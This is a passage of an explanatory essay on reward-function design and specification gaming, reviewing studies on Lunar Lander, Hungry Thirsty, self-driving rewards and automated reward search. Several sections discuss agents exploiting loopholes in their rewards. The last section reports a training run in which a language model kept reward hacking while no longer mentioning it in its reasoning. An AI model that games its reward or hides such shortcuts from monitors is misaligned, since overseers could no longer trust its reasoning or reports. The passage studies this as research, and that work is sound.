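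A follow-up removed some of these limitations. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of the pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants saw the resulting returns for the clips, and six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when participants had seen the score and 20% when they had not.

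With groups this small, the averages are a poor guide to how individuals did. Four of the five people without the score had agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth had one that landed 99% of the time. In the group with the score, three people had agents that landed 99% or 100% of the time, and the others had agents with success rates of 60%, 17% and 0%. The reported p-value of 0.042 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

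A high score did not guarantee a good reward function either. One participant's weights scored 0.68, but their agents never landed on the pad, while another's scored 0.62 and their agents always did. A third participant rewarded only a safe landing by setting the other seven weights to zero. These weights scored 0.73, but the agents landed on the pad only 17% of the time, probably because the reward was so sparse. The score does not measure how easy a reward function is to learn from.

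Participants in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so the score did not make tuning quick. None of them could train an agent while tuning. The study therefore does not show whether the score works better than ordinary trial and error, or whether it would help designers who use both. Muslimani and colleagues also tried learning the weights directly from the 148 comparisons. Agents trained with those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who had the score.

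### Goals compared with rewards

Another possible remedy is to let people state a goal instead of a reward function. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this on fifteen people, most of whom had never taken a course on AI. Participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they specified the behaviour both as a goal and as a reward function. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward function was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

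The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. People often listed facts that had been true only along the way. They might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. Five new participants then saw videos that highlighted when facts stopped being true, and got 73% of goals and 67% of reward functions right. In a third version, 15 people gave points only for facts, not actions, and got 67% of both goals and reward functions right.

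A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour by choosing one of three videos. They were right 93% of the time when given a goal and 91% when given a reward function. Most participants still preferred goals. In the main study, participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward function.

Rani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that non-experts can specify rewards about as well as goals. The samples are too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction, and the low score for goals in the main study seems to be largely due to the videos. The results also do not contradict those for the 30 experts. Participants had to reproduce one behaviour in one fixed setting, whereas a reward function for Hungry Thirsty has to work in every layout, even though thirst is random. Agents in these simpler tasks also could not get stuck in loops, so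 the study could not test for mistakes like rewarding an agent for waiting at the water.

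## The authors' wider critique and its bearing on specification gaming

Booth and colleagues could check each reward function for Hungry Thirsty because the task has an agreed measure of success and is small enough for a computer to work out a near-optimal policy. Driving has neither advantage. Three of Booth's co-authors, Knox, Allievi and Stone, had already worked with Holger Banzhaf and Felix Schmitt to look for ways to find faults in reward functions for driving.

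### The audit of driving papers

Knox and colleagues developed eight "sanity checks" and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. The other four only identify warning signs, one of which is trial-and-error design.

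A reward function fails the check for unsafe shaping if it includes terms that score how the car drives instead of what the drive achieves, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. For example, they rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight shaped reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined in detail came with a separate statement of the task reward.

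Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement. A penalty for fuel use could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. But fuel is a real cost of the trip, so if the designer weights it correctly, the car will still accelerate to avoid a collision. Staying in the middle of the lane has no value in itself, so any safety the car gives up for it is a loss.

Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, a pair that people find easy to rank. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return. One of the seven reward functions deducts 10 for a collision but adds up to 1 per step for speed, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

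The check for risk tolerance asks how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn a higher expected return. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, uses the same returns as the self-driving example above: 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

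10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so driving has the higher expected return as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. Lowering the threshold to one crash in 100,000 trips would require a penalty of about a million. Even that might not work, because some algorithms clip rewards to a narrow range. If the range is −1 to 1, the penalty for a crash is only as large as the reward for a successful trip, and the threshold rises to one trip in two.

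None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Seven had failed the previous check, so under them even a car that crashed on every trip would score higher than a parked one. The stricter of the other two would still favour driving over staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues' figure for the teenager is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 allows for a large error. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine papers, which was about a racing video game.

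A safe, completed trip would normally earn more than a crash, so an agent able to drive safely would still have reason to do so. These results therefore do not mean that the researchers trained cars to crash. A reward function could fail both checks and still be valid in the sense that Booth and colleagues use, because validity depends only on the best policy. The fault matters when even the best available policy is dangerous, because people would then want the car to stay parked but the reward function would favour driving.

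One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an agent early in training crashes often, and may learn never to move if it loses a million points each time. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

### Defining the reward twice

This reply rests on the principle that nobody should rewrite a problem to suit a candidate solution. A designer who permanently lowers the crash penalty because the agent won't leave the car park has changed the definition of good driving to suit one learner at one stage of its training. Later agents then train on the lower penalty even if they don't need it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, so the reward function may be used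 in conditions where it hasn't been tested, even if the algorithm stays the same.

Booth and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. One is tuning a separate shaping reward, which fits this principle easily because shaping is part of the solution. The other is revising the task reward when the designer understands the task differently after watching the agent. This second use is hard to apply, because a designer who sees bad driving and raises a penalty may be correcting the task, helping the learner, or doing some of each.

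Booth and colleagues apply the same principle when they propose defining the reward twice. For Hungry Thirsty, the task reward could be [0, 0, 1, 1] and the training reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. They would treat the training reward as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox adds that designers should plot both returns during training. If the training return keeps rising while the task return stalls or falls, the training reward is probably encouraging the wrong behavior.

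Knox recommends the same separation for the discount factor. Self-driving software often makes ten decisions per second, and at that rate a discount factor of 0.99 gives an event 23 seconds away a tenth of the weight of an immediate one. This may help an algorithm learn, but passengers would not consider a crash in 23 seconds only a tenth as bad as a crash now.

The experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty already had something close to this separation because their notebook plotted both measures, but 53% still submitted a function that didn't encode the task. Writing down the task reward separately makes such errors easier to detect but doesn't prevent them.

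The task reward for driving is itself hard to write. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress towards the destination as the share of the route covered. By this measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers need no arbitrary weights. Even deaths could be included, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But they do not offer a finished reward function.

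Knox's slides sketch a procedure for writing a reward function. The designer picks a few outcomes that distinguish success from failure, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights until the function ranks outcomes and gambles between them as people would. This also involves trial and error, but the designer corrects the function by comparing it with human judgements instead of by watching how an agent learns.

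### Reading a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the assumption that the written reward function may be wrong. The agent uses it as evidence about what the designer wanted:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a designer with this goal would have written this function. It is high if the function leads to behaviour that serves the goal well in the environments the designer had in mind.

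P23's reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], shows how this could help. It works on adjacent corners but not on opposite ones. Suppose P23 had thought only about adjacent corners. The function would then be consistent with wanting the agent to eat as much as possible, but also with valuing the absence of thirst for its own sake. These goals call for different behaviour on opposite corners, so an agent that considered both possible would have a reason to act cautiously or ask.

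Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many experts wrote functions that worked only in some layouts. The support is partial, because the method works best when the written function at least suits the environments the designer considered, and five of the 30 functions failed even on adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues suggest building designers' typical errors into the inference. A program designed on the assumption that people score states by how good they look could interpret P25's [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] as a ranking of states rather than an instruction to collect 0.3 per step at the water. Booth and colleagues did not build or test such a program.

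They also point to a 2021 tool by Jerry Zhi-Yang He and Anca Dragan that searches for environments where the written reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. For P23, one such environment would have food and water in opposite corners.

### Invalid rewards, overfit rewards and specification gaming

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but not the intended one. Knox and colleagues object that both terms "unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed objective. They prefer to speak of loopholes that an agent can learn.

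The objection fits Hungry Thirsty well. Under P25's function, an agent that drinks for all 200 steps has found the best policy, and a better learning algorithm would find it more reliably. The agent's only information about what P25 wanted is the four numbers, so the fault is entirely in the reward function. The objection is weaker for a system that also receives instructions in words and could notice that its behaviour conflicts with them, although the designer would still be responsible for the reward.

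Overfitting is a different failure, in which a reward function suits some algorithms or settings better than others. It can happen even when the function's best policy is exactly right, as it is for [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Agents that do badly in that case have learned less well rather than exploited the reward function, and a different algorithm or more training might fix that. A reward function can also be both invalid and overfit.

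Knox and colleagues describe a test that can distinguish a loophole in the reward function from a learning problem. The designer takes a recorded run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole. With the reward function [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], an agent that goes hungry for a whole run has an undiscounted return of −10, and each fed step would add 0.55. Eating more always raises the return, so an agent that keeps wandering hungry has a learning problem.

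Trial and error may be good at removing obvious loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic ones in the driving papers and think designers would have noticed and fixed any. The seven survey respondents who had closed a loophole fit this explanation. But researchers are also unlikely to publish a paper about a car that drives in circles, so published work would contain few obvious loopholes even if trial and error didn't remove them.

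Subtler loopholes are harder to notice. In the racing game, the reward for staying near the centre of the track kept cars from taking the best line through corners, but they still completed the track. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A car that crashes on one trip in a thousand has about a 90% chance of completing 100 test drives without a crash. Some faults appear only in conditions the designer never tested, such as when food and water are in opposite corners. Others affect something nobody measures, such as how frightening the ride is for passengers. An agent may also find a loophole only when it trains for longer than it did during tuning.

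Repeated revision could therefore make a reward function look more trustworthy than it is, because each round removes only the faults that the designer can see.

### Automated trial and error

Language models can now run the whole process of writing a reward function, training an agent and revising the function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems. In a typical search, a language model writes eight reward functions in each of five rounds, and the system trains an agent with each one. The total of 40 functions is about ten times as many as the average expert tried in the Hungry Thirsty study.

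The researchers tested 30 design choices taken from earlier systems or their own ideas, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most under its own reward function
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- showing the model the last four turns of its history
- scoring each reward function by the agent's success at the task

The last of these resembles the proposal to define the reward twice, because the system trains on one measure and selects on another. With 30 choices, one might look helpful by chance. Many of the other 26 had uncertain effects, so some may still be useful.

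In the benchmark, the researchers also measured how far each round's best reward function was from the reward supplied with the task, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. They tested four methods on each of ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds of search, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose significantly in ten. The searches improved the trained agents without bringing the rewards closer to the supplied one. One would expect this if the searches were fitting rewards to the learning algorithm, but it isn't proof, because the researchers did not retrain agents on the same rewards with a different algorithm, and the supplied rewards are themselves hand-written and shaped.

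A high score did not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched video clips and rated whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On two tasks for a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly. The researchers then hand-wrote simple policies that earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. The benchmark's human-written reward was therefore flawed, regardless of what the language model had added.

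Both raters were authors of the paper and knew the study's purpose, though not which system had produced each clip. Across the benchmark, they agreed less about naturalness than about completion, but on the humanoid tasks 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale. An odd gait can be harmless if the designer cares only about speed, but the raters also gave much lower marks for completion on these tasks than the benchmark did. In another case, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

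Some systems avoid the benchmark's reward by having a model that can interpret images judge the agent's behaviour. The model was about as accurate as human raters on poor policies, but on high-scoring ones its average error was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the raters. Its judgements therefore become less useful as the agents improve. Automation makes it easy to try many reward functions, but someone still has to supply a reliable way to choose between them. If that method is flawed, a more thorough search is more likely to find a reward function that exploits the flaws.

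### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Rewards can also have unwanted effects when developers use them to train language models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During this run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in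 mentions.

These figures concern the effect of one kind of training pressure, not the effect of revising a reward function by trial and error, but they fit the pattern of a loophole. If the reward falls when a model mentions a shortcut, the model can earn more by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. Comparing the rewards for two answers that differ only in whether they mention the shortcut would reveal such a loophole.

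The Hungry Thirsty study cannot show how common such effects are. Its experts chose four numbers for an agent on a small grid, while the rewards for language models often come from other models that score text. Knox argues that the "reward function" developers use to train language models on human preferences is not a reward function in the usual sense.
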